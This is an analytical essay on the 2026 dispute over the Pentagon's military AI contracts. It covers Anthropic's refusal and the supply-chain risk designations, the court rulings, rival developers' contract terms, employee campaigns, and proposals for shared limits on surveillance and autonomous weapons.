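| **Deployment** | Classified networks, through Palantir and cloud providers | Cloud only | Access to commercial models, including on Google's infrastructure | Classified systems, details unknown |
| **Remedy for breach** | Stop supplying new models | Termination | Not public | Not public |

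### Searching purchased location data

Suppose the Pentagon buys a year of location records for five million phones in the United States. An analyst asks a model to reconstruct the movements of one named American, then to list every phone that was at a protest and work out where each owner lives.

Such analysis is probably legal. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune that no law stops the government from buying such data in bulk and analyzing it with AI (*OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, 2026). Warren says the Pentagon regularly buys large datasets that include information about Americans.

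Anthropic's limit would probably forbid the protest search, because that search goes through millions of people's records to identify the people in a crowd. The limit might not forbid following one person, which is surveillance but not mass surveillance.

Under OpenAI's original terms, both requests could go ahead, since the Pentagon could argue that data for sale is not "private information". The March amendment plainly prohibits the deliberate tracking of one American, because it isn't limited to mass surveillance. On this point it is stricter than Anthropic's limit. It probably prohibits the protest search too, but a government lawyer could use Carson's argument that a single search is neither tracking nor monitoring. If the analyst was looking for a foreign agent in the crowd, the lawyer could add that the surveillance of everyone else was unintentional. A filter that blocked the search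 would protect the protesters better than the amendment, if the Pentagon let OpenAI keep it.

Google's contract would probably allow both requests. The first is not mass surveillance. For the second, the Pentagon could say that an analyst reviewing the list provides "appropriate human oversight", and Google could not veto the search if it was lawful. If Gemini's filter blocked either request, the Pentagon could ask Google to help change the filter. As far as is publicly known, Grok could also handle both requests, so an analyst could use it to run a search that OpenAI's filter had blocked.

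## What refusing cost Anthropic and what it kept

Anthropic lost its agreement of up to $200 million, as a supplier that refuses a customer's terms would expect. But the government also took steps that an ordinary customer could not. It barred Anthropic from working on other companies' defense contracts, told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and told military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic altogether. These three measures are the penalty, p, in the sellers' game.

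A developer can estimate a lost sale in advance, but the government's penalty for refusing is harder to predict because it depends on what officials do and how much of it the courts allow. By late November the courts had blocked most of the penalty against Anthropic but upheld the part that keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

### Two designations and a wider threat

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk twice on March 3, under separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Congress passed the older law, section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010 because it feared attacks through a globalized technology industry. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons, but only if there is a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert them.

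The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the relevant part is section 4713 of Title 41. It covers information technology more broadly, and its definition refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person" rather than an adversary. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment describes the law as rarely used and points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

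Neither law supports what Hegseth announced on February 27. His post on X barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the post would have barred an airline that carries troops from using Claude to answer passengers' questions. The government later conceded that the order had no statutory basis but never withdrew it.

In court, the Justice Department described a much smaller ban. It said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The section 3252 designation would not even stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, as long as Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*,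 had read the Pentagon's letter similarly and told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected.

The four measures and their status in late November were:

| Measure | What it barred | Status |
|---|---|---|
| President's order | All federal agencies from using Claude | Blocked since March 26 |
| Hegseth's post | Military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Blocked since March 26 |
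| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | Blocked since March 26, struck down August 27 |
| Section 4713 designation | Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | In force, upheld September 25 |

### Judge Lin's rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The rest of the case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. On March 26, after the full penalty had lasted 27 days, she issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked the first three measures. Her order did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude or prevent it from switching to other vendors.

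Lin kept that distinction in her final decision on August 27. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the Pentagon may choose its AI vendor but may not punish a company for criticizing it. To win on this point, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the penalties. In his post, Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo justifying the designation that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

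The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded. The limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic security clearances and praised its work. Nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. If that were true, Anthropic could not have removed the risk by signing.

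She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, because the law is aimed at covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its objections openly. The procedure was also poor. Michael's four-page memo was the only analysis supporting the designation, and he wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. The Pentagon's rules assign that assessment to its intelligence chief, not to the official negotiating the contract. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered a milder measure.

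Anthropic also had no chance to respond beforehand, although it could easily have corrected the memo's claim that it might disable Claude during an operation. Lin based this point partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling issued nine days earlier. The court had held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a Chinese military company.

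On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email is strong evidence that he did not fear sabotage, since he would hardly have wanted a new contract with a saboteur. It is weaker evidence that the government was punishing speech. An official who wanted to punish the refusal itself would also have welcomed a deal, because it would have ended the refusal.

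Lin accepted only some of Anthropic's claims. She rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk quotes the court as reasoning that Anthropic faced only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", while a suspension would have required judges to manage how the military obtained AI during a war.

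At the hearing in May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might justify the designation. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach.

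The judges divided the same way on September 25 in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Katsas writing for himself and Rao, and Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude created a risk covered by the 2018 law. The majority also accepted that a vendor's ability to influence its model can be a security risk. Reuters quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

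Henderson disagreed about the law's definition of a supply-chain risk and thought Anthropic did not meet it. On a related point, the legal scholar Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words point to different threats.

Both courts could be right about their statutes, since only one of the laws requires an adversary, but their views on retaliation are much harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit held that the designation came from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms rather than from its speech (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). That court was reviewing only a formal designation, while Lin also had two insulting social media posts before her. But Lin found the section 3252 designation retaliatory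 too, and Hegseth made both designations on the same day, relying mainly on Michael's memo.

If Lin is right, the government may drop the next company that refuses but may not punish it for explaining its refusal in public. If the D.C. Circuit is right, the refusal can be enough for a designation even if the company keeps quiet.

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same panel or by all the court's active judges. Anthropic argues the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. The 2018 law lets a secretary delay notice for urgent national security needs, so this second argument depends on whether the need was urgent. The Pentagon's six-month phase-out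 makes the urgency harder to believe.

The court had not ruled on the rehearing request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive. Those cases make a rehearing plausible, but three in eight years are weak evidence that it is likely, since the court turns down most such requests.

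### The risk of keeping technical control

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning may matter more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. Anthropic could influence only how it trained the next model, while OpenAI says it can run and update its own filters. If a vendor's ability to influence a model is a security risk, OpenAI's arrangement creates a larger risk than Anthropic's.

A developer whose limit is only written in a contract depends on the customer to obey it, but one that can enforce the limit with a filter gives the Pentagon a reason to call the developer a risk. OpenAI's contract may protect it in practice, because the Pentagon agreed to the arrangement and would look inconsistent if it later objected. That may not be enough, since the Pentagon had also cleared Anthropic for classified work with its two limits in place.

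A developer that gives up its filters still trains its models, and nobody can fully inspect the effects of that training. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining difference between vendors was how far the Pentagon trusted them, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling largely leaves that judgment to the secretary. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticizes the decision for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

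The best argument for the government applies even if Anthropic isn't malicious. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that the military faces uncertainty whenever the vendor of an essential system reserves control over lawful uses. His institute, the America First Policy Institute, supports the administration, and he filed a brief on the government's side. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

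His point is a good reason not to depend on such a vendor, but a weaker reason to designate one, since the Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic. The government answered that this would not keep Claude out of other contractors' products. That is a real gap, because Claude had reached the Pentagon mainly through Palantir. But Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules also provide ways to exclude subcontractors, and that Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memo.

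### What Anthropic lost

The $200 million was a ceiling rather than a guaranteed payment, so the direct loss was probably smaller. The exclusion from subcontracts could cost more in the long run, because it applies to every defense contractor that might have built Claude into a product for the Pentagon. There is no public figure for what that business was worth.

Anthropic told the court that if all the penalties took effect, it expected to lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total 2026 revenue. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions. The court record supports a more limited claim, since the estimate there is for losses if the injunction ended. Anthropic also had a reason to estimate high, because it needed to show serious harm.

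Some of the harm was immediate. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, even though that agency has nothing to do with weapons and neither designation covered it.

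Customers were also reacting to warnings from several law firms that the measures might reach very far, not just to the formal ban. After the September decision, lawyers at Blank Rome were still advising contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor with a large Pentagon business and a small Claude subscription has little reason to test where the ban ends. The designation therefore probably costs Anthropic some sales that the government admits are legal.

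Anthropic lost at least one investor. 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic easily replaced the money. Particle News reports a later funding round of $65 billion that valued the company at about $965 billion. Even a $900 million investment would have been less than 1.5% of that round.

### Revenue and the stock-market listing

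The losses look small next to Anthropic's sales. Fortune reported that the company's November 2 securities filing showed revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $200 million in about 26 hours. In February, when revenue was running at roughly $14 billion a year, that would have taken about five days.

Losing the "multiple billions" would have hurt much more. Even $2 billion was a seventh of February's annual revenue rate, though it was only 6% of the about $33 billion in revenue that the filing's growth rates imply for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic refused when the possible loss was large relative to its size, then grew so fast that the same loss would have mattered much less.

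Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, raising about $81 billion. AP reported that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. The section 4713 designation was in force at the time, and the D.C. Circuit had upheld it eight weeks earlier. Investors evidently did not expect the designation to cripple Anthropic, although they might have valued the company even higher without it. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but in its filing it attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts.

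These figures do not show that refusing was good for business. Revenue was already rising quickly before the dispute became public. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* puts the annual rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so it had grown by more than half by February. It passed $65 billion in July. Better models and general demand for AI could explain most or all of the growth. Weiss Ratings also warns that Anthropic may count some sales through cloud partners in full where its competitors count only their own share, which would make its revenue look larger by comparison.

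The government told Lin that Anthropic's growth proved it had suffered no real stigma. She gave the argument little weight because the injunction had by then blocked most of the penalty. Her objection also applies to the claim that refusing caused the growth. Testing that claim would require knowing how Anthropic would have grown if it had signed in February, which nobody can observe.

No published figure measures how many customers or recruits Anthropic's refusal attracted or put off. A principled refusal could plausibly attract both, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief on Anthropic's side, which suggests some goodwill among people it might want to hire.

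Anthropic clearly kept its two limits, its commercial business and, for now, the right to sell to civilian agencies. When Hegseth announced on February 27 that he would designate the company, Anthropic replied that no punishment would change its position, and it did not give way. That should make its later promises more believable. However, the limits no longer restrict the Pentagon, because it no longer uses Claude.

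### What a rival could learn

A developer with mostly commercial customers could reasonably conclude that it can survive a refusal. That was much less clear in February, when Anthropic had to decide without knowing whether a court would block the wider ban. Officials had also threatened to force it to supply Claude without limits. A developer deciding now knows that one judge stopped the broadest measures within four weeks, but also that an appeals court has allowed the Pentagon to exclude a vendor over its contract terms. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argues in its petition that the appeals court's decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

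How much a company loses by refusing depends on how much of its revenue comes from government work. Suppose Pentagon-related customers provide 5% of one developer's revenue and 60% of another's. If a full ban destroys between half and all of that business, as Anthropic estimated, the less dependent developer loses 2.5% to 5% of its revenue. If it were growing as fast as Anthropic did in the third quarter, it would make up even the larger loss in under two weeks. The more dependent developer loses 30% to 60% of its revenue, which could force it to close.

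Large companies are exposed in another way, because refusing could put their other military business at risk. The section 3252 letter covered the products of Anthropic's subsidiaries and affiliates as well as its own, which mattered little because Anthropic sells little besides Claude. A similar letter to Google could have threatened its cloud contracts with the Pentagon, and one to SpaceX could have threatened the computer systems behind its military satellite business. Either company could easily afford to lose a $200 million AI agreement, but refusing would risk much more than that, even if its lawyers thought it would eventually win in court.

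Small defense contractors are the least able to refuse the Pentagon. Anthropic could pay for lawsuits in two courts and wait five months for Lin's final decision while its other sales grew. A start-up with one large Pentagon contract might run out of money before a decision came, which helps explain why the start-ups backed by J2 Ventures dropped Claude within days.

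## Attempts and proposals to hold a common line

The Pentagon could punish Anthropic without losing access to frontier models because it expected to buy them from Anthropic's rivals. If all the leading developers had refused together, punishing them would have meant blacklisting nearly every company that could supply such a model. Several people tried to organize a joint refusal in 2026, most of them employees rather than executives. They collected signatures, filed court briefs and won some public support, but no other leading developer refused.

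### The two days before the deadline

On Thursday, February 26, the day Amodei publicly refused, employees of Google and OpenAI were collecting signatures for an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to put aside their differences and refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused. The signers believed the Pentagon was making each company afraid that the other would give in, and wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

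Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI by late that afternoon. That was about one in 250 OpenAI employees and fewer than one in 1,000 at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Fortune (2026) reported on March 10 that the total had grown to nearly 900, but OpenAI had signed with the Pentagon by then.

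The same Thursday evening, Altman sent his staff a memo that seemed to grant much of what the letter asked. He called the dispute "an issue for the whole industry" and wrote that OpenAI had long opposed mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. In a CNBC interview on Friday morning, quoted in OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026), he criticized the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act, and by late that evening he had a deal with the Pentagon.

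Altman wrote in the memo that he still wanted a classified contract, and that it should cover every use except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. Anthropic's limits applied even to lawful uses, whereas Altman's wording treated surveillance and weapons as uses that the law or the technology already ruled out. He could therefore keep the principle and still accept "all lawful uses" terms. In the passages that Axios published, he did not promise to wait for Anthropic.

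Altman later admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). He said he had hurried to calm a fight that might end with the government seizing or coercing an AI company. He also asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every developer, and OpenAI says it asked specifically for a settlement with Anthropic. His motive may have been sincere, but the deal didn't calm the fight. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic four days later, when a second replacement for Claude was already under contract.

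OpenAI faced a backlash for signing. Leo Gao, one of its alignment researchers, publicly called the contract's extra restrictions "window dressing". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy. Critics urged ChatGPT users to switch, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. This pressure came too late to stop the deal, but it probably helped produce the March amendment on surveillance, the clearest effect that employees and customers had on any of the contracts.

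### The court briefs

Thirty-seven employees of Google and OpenAI, signing as individuals, filed a brief on March 9 in support of Anthropic's lawsuit, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. The best known was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Protect Democracy, the advocacy group that filed the brief for them, quotes from it in *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* (2026). The signers wrote that even the best current AI systems are too unreliable to choose and kill targets on their own, and that developers should not offer them for mass surveillance of Americans. But they added that there are "various ways to establish these guardrails", which left their employers free to choose weaker ones than Anthropic's.

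Microsoft (2026) filed its own brief the next day. It builds Claude into products it sells to the Pentagon, and most of the brief concerns the cost of removing Claude. Hegseth had given his department six months to stop using Claude but contractors no time. Microsoft asked the judge for a temporary pause, and urged the Pentagon and the technology companies to find "a collective path" that the military, developers and the public could support.

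Microsoft also stated limits, which were looser than Anthropic's. It opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance or to "start a war without human control". The second limit would not rule out a drone that chose its own targets in a war already under way.

In their briefs, the researchers and Microsoft defended Anthropic's right to refuse without being punished. Neither brief committed a company to refuse anything, and in May Microsoft was one of the eight companies on the Pentagon's list.

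### Google's two months

Google signed two months after OpenAI, so its employees had the most time to organize. The fullest account is *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), by Alex Turner, a research scientist who left over the deal. Turner was campaigning against the deal, and because he avoids quoting private conversations, readers cannot check much of what he reports about executives.

Turner thought Google could ignore 100 departing engineers but not the loss of a few people it could hardly replace. He focused on Dean, who in 2018 had signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In late February about 250 employees signed Turner's petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed the two limits. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports more than 100 signatures, which may be an earlier count.

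He chose not to rely on a large group of senior staff threatening to resign. He reasoned that management could offer a few of them retention bonuses of perhaps $15 million each, and that the rest would then doubt one another and stay. The companies had the same problem trusting each other.

Turner had lunch with Dean on March 17, hoping that Dean would threaten to leave. He guesses from the weakness of Google's eventual contract that Dean never did. The contract is thin evidence, because Google might have signed the same terms despite a threat if it feared the government more. Dean left in August to launch a start-up, and no public information connects his departure to the deal.

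Through March, senior managers assured Turner that Google would not accept "all lawful use" terms. He wrote a memo explaining why he expected Google to accept them, but failed to persuade the managers. On April 1 he sent Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, a 25-page counterproposal. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff. Their junior colleagues liked the proposal but told Turner he would not hear back for months, and the senior staff never gave him an assessment.

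The campaign may have slowed the deal. In March the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because of Project Maven and partly because its researchers had signed the court brief. Turner, who recruited Dean and several others to sign, takes some credit for that reluctance. But the officials worried that Google might pull out again, and their hesitation did not lead to stronger limits.

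On April 27 more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject the deal, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Their main argument, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, was that Google cannot see how anyone uses its models on an isolated classified network and so would have to take the Pentagon's word. The press reported the signed deal within about a day. Turner learned of it at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat, and says Google never announced it internally.

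The letter had about a thousand names by early May, according to Fortune (2026). Turner left on June 9. He knows of one other person who resigned over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security.

These campaigns made different demands, so an executive who wanted to compromise would have had trouble knowing which to accept. The February letter and the petition to Dean asked for Anthropic's two limits. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reports that the April letter asked Google to refuse all classified work. Anthropic itself had done such work since 2024. Turner signed the April letter but thought it drew the line in the wrong place. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* describes another letter, in which workers also demanded that Google, Microsoft and Amazon disclose their contracts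 with immigration agencies.

### Why no common line formed

xAI's agreement became public three days before the open letter, so a joint refusal could never have included every leading developer. It may not have needed to, because Axios reported that week that Grok was not seen as a wholesale alternative to Claude. But xAI's signature could still have made the effort look lost, especially to Google, which by April had seen OpenAI sign too.

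OpenAI knew where Anthropic stood when it signed its agreement, because Anthropic's refusal and Altman's support for the same limits were both public by Friday morning. The open letter's explanation, that the companies didn't know each other's positions, therefore accounts for less than it seems to.

The companies could not easily compare contract wording. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic had rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg Government that the Pentagon's last offer included some of Anthropic's own language, but that Anthropic thought the department could set the limits aside when it saw a need. OpenAI wrote that it didn't know why Anthropic could not reach the deal. OpenAI may have sincerely believed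 it was holding a line that Anthropic thought OpenAI had abandoned. Separate negotiations mattered mainly because they let companies use the same words for different commitments.

The Friday deadline was Anthropic's, so it only partly explains OpenAI's haste. It explains Google's decision even less well, because Google had two months to study the clauses OpenAI had published and still accepted weaker ones. Turner was worried about a different deadline, July 8, when the Pentagon's standard language was due in every AI contract.

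Exposure to government pressure explains Google's case better. In his memo, Turner pointed to the company's many government contracts and its antitrust cases. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023, had speculated in 2025 that it dropped its ban on military AI because it feared the administration would treat it badly, though he said he had no inside information. Microsoft also has a lot of government business, yet it opposed the designation in court, so exposure doesn't force a company to keep quiet, although Microsoft was also protecting its own products.

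All these explanations assume that the executives wanted to hold the line, and some may not have. Hassabis has defended Google's change of policy by saying that the world has become more dangerous and that companies need to work with governments. Even so, Google withdrew in February from the Pentagon's $100 million contest for drone-swarm software after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources, according to Bloomberg reporting that Turner quotes. (Axios had counted only xAI and OpenAI among the leading developers that bid.) A reviewer can see what a drone contest is for, but can't tell from a contract for "any lawful government purpose" how the technology will be used.

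The two companies probably gave way for different reasons. OpenAI seems to have thought, or at least told itself, that its terms preserved the limits. Google had already dropped its ban on weapons work, had more to lose from a fight, and probably saw that refusing would no longer leave the Pentagon short of vendors.

### Refusing together

Just Security made the simplest proposal, which was for every leading developer to reject "all lawful uses" terms. The Pentagon would then have to negotiate because it would have few other places to go. Just Security argued that a promise to stay within the law is unverifiable, because its meaning depends on classified interpretations and a vendor cannot audit use inside a classified system. It also warned that the public blames companies that enable harm, as Facebook found after the ethnic cleansing in Myanmar.

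The plan needed no new institution, which was an advantage with only days left. But it included no common clause, no way to check compliance and no penalty for leaving to take the contract. The companies could make leaving harder by publishing one identical clause and promising to disclose any change to it. Employees and customers would then learn quickly if a company weakened or dropped the clause, although the Pentagon might classify the important parts.

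A joint refusal that began in February would have become harder to maintain with each supplier the Pentagon signed that spring. An agreement among competitors not to sell also raises antitrust questions, even if it holds.

### The same terms for every vendor

Altman's request points to a different design, in which the Pentagon writes the same limits into every contract. A developer could not win business by offering looser terms, so keeping the limits would not put it at a disadvantage. The companies also would not have to trust one another, because the Pentagon would enforce the common line.

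OpenAI asked for its terms to be available to all developers, which would not stop a rival from accepting looser ones. A common line would hold only if the Pentagon promised not to agree to looser terms with any developer, and OpenAI did not ask for that. Google's reported terms are looser than OpenAI's, so either the Pentagon never offered Google the same wording or Google did not insist on it.

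The larger difficulty is that the Pentagon also wants uniform terms, but without the limits, as Hegseth made clear in his January memo. Lewin used uniformity as an argument against Anthropic when he said it had rejected a compromise that others accepted. A design that depends on the buyer's good will is least reliable when the limits restrict something the buyer wants to do.

OpenAI reported in March that the Pentagon planned a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. The group could at least agree on what terms like "tracking" and "human control" mean, so that two companies claiming the same limit would be promising the same thing. But the Pentagon would host the group, and the companies would have little power to insist on anything.

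### Turner's framework

The counterproposal Turner sent to Hassabis was much more detailed. He later published a version for any company in *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (Turner, 2026). Its two standards cover some of the gaps in Anthropic's limits.

The standard for weapons requires a named person to make an independent judgment about each use of force. A system fails if it proposes targets too fast for anyone to assess properly, even if a human is nominally in charge. Automatic defenses against incoming missiles are exempt, which would address Michael's example of a 90-second warning.

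On surveillance, the company's AI may not be used to build profiles of individuals from bulk data, including purchased data, unless specific facts already justify investigating them. An analyst could not use the model to identify everyone whose phone was at a protest, and would need a judge's approval to reconstruct one American's movements. Foreigners also get some protection. Turner regretted having left them out of the February petition to improve its chances.

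If the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" terms, the company would ask to see the legal memoranda explaining why the intended uses were lawful. Lawyers and staff with security clearances would read them, and a neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance. The company would keep the ability to monitor the model and suspend service within 72 hours for any work that might involve either standard. On isolated networks it would supply only narrow models, for tasks such as translation, with licenses that expire after a year.

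Inside the company, a seven-member review body would examine the riskier contracts before they were signed, normally within ten business days. Four members would come from AI research, two from the teams that sell to or work with government, and one from a field such as the law of war. The body could not block a contract. The chief scientist or chief executive could overrule it, but would have to explain why in writing. An annual report to the company's AI employees would include the number of times this had happened. To abolish the body, executives would have to give staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings.

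Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected these terms. He argues that Google could then have walked away, and that showing independence earlier might have let it form a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. That is possible, but the framework then depends on a company already willing to walk away.

Several parts of the proposal would be hard to carry out. The Pentagon has little reason to show a vendor its classified legal advice, and it could block the audit by never agreeing on an auditor. The power to suspend service has also become riskier since the D.C. Circuit accepted in September that a vendor's influence over its model can be a security risk. Turner notes that the company need not use that power during a military operation, but Michael objected to a vendor having it at all.

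The override count has a different weakness. It is meant to restrain executives by informing employees, but Google's executives signed a contract in April despite objections from hundreds of employees. Those employees had not seen the contract, however. A report that executives had overruled their own experts, for example, six times would give employees something more definite to organize around and would be harder to dismiss than a petition.

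One company's internal rules also do not bind its rivals. If Google adopted the framework and OpenAI did not, the Pentagon could send the restricted work to OpenAI. To prevent that, each leading developer would have to adopt similar standards and reveal enough about its overrides for the others to trust it, but Turner's report would go only to employees.

### A standard from outside the companies

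An independent body could write the limits on government use, and each developer could decide for itself whether to put them in its contracts. Shared definitions would let outsiders tell whether two companies had made the same promise. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner concludes that society cannot rely on ethically motivated people to stand firm, and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

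The 2018 weapons pledge, organized by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, was an early attempt at a shared text. More than 5,000 people signed it, including Dean and Hassabis, and Google DeepMind signed as an organization. Signatories promised to neither "participate in nor support" the development, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks Google's contract breaks that promise. A signatory could reply that selling a general model without prohibiting weapons use is not the same as supporting such weapons. The pledge included no procedure for settling such a disagreement, so each signatory could interpret it for themselves.

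The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, founded in 2024, shows how hard it is to set a standard during a crisis. Turner attended its Paris conference on February 25, two days before Anthropic's deadline. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who chairs its steering committee and has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, agreed to poll members on a statement defending Anthropic's right to refuse. A show of hands was nearly unanimous, but according to Turner the poll never took place and the association made no statement. Its interim director told him that the association needed more time and was unsure which principle to cite, among other reasons.

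Turner attributes this to a lack of courage. Lack of preparation may explain some of it, since an association with no agreed position would struggle to adopt one in two days, but it doesn't explain the silence over the two months before Google signed. A useful standard would have to exist before the dispute, with someone authorized to decide whether a particular contract meets it.

Trade associations already have staff and members in the industry, and four of them, including TechNet, filed a joint brief in Anthropic's case. Agreeing on a clause about surveillance or weapons would be much harder, because an association would need the support of members that have already accepted the Pentagon's terms. It would be under pressure to choose wording loose enough for all of them to sign.

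An outside standard would also still depend on developers adopting it. The Pentagon could buy from a developer that didn't, and could keep any auditor off its classified networks. The standard's main benefit would be to show when a company backs away from its limits, which helps only if employees, customers or investors then penalize the company for doing so.

### Whether a few companies should decide

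Each of these designs strengthens the democratic objection to the limits. When Anthropic refused alone, it could say that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. If all the leading developers refused together, they could not say this. A handful of executives whom voters cannot remove would be deciding that the military may not do something that Congress allows and the president wants.

Companies that could jointly hold the two limits could also agree to refuse missile defense work, or to sell nothing to a president they disliked. Altman told his critics that he was terrified by the idea of AI companies that "act like they have more power than the government" and surprised that so many people trusted unelected executives over officials who answer to Congress. Michael had already called it undemocratic for even one company to add its own rules.

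Protect Democracy replies that the companies' limits are essential because no meaningful legal or oversight mechanism checks these uses, and that both limits have bipartisan support. The argument is stronger for surveillance, where the law is older than the technology, than for weapons, where the Pentagon has a policy specifically for autonomous weapons. Congress may also have left a gap in the law on purpose, and popular support for a rule does not give a company the authority to make it.

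Just Security's point about secrecy is harder to dismiss. If officials decide in classified memoranda what counts as lawful, voters cannot see what those officials have allowed, and a company that defers to "the law" is deferring to the officials who want to use its product. This supports Turner's demand to see the legal reasoning, though showing the reasoning to a vendor would not make it public.

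Others have defended the limits by appealing to a seller's freedom. Russell told the Paris conference that a company should be able to decline to sell its product for a particular purpose "without threat of economic destruction". That is a good defense of Anthropic, but it doesn't establish that companies have a right to refuse jointly. Russell said it seemed to be up to Google and OpenAI whether they took the same stand.

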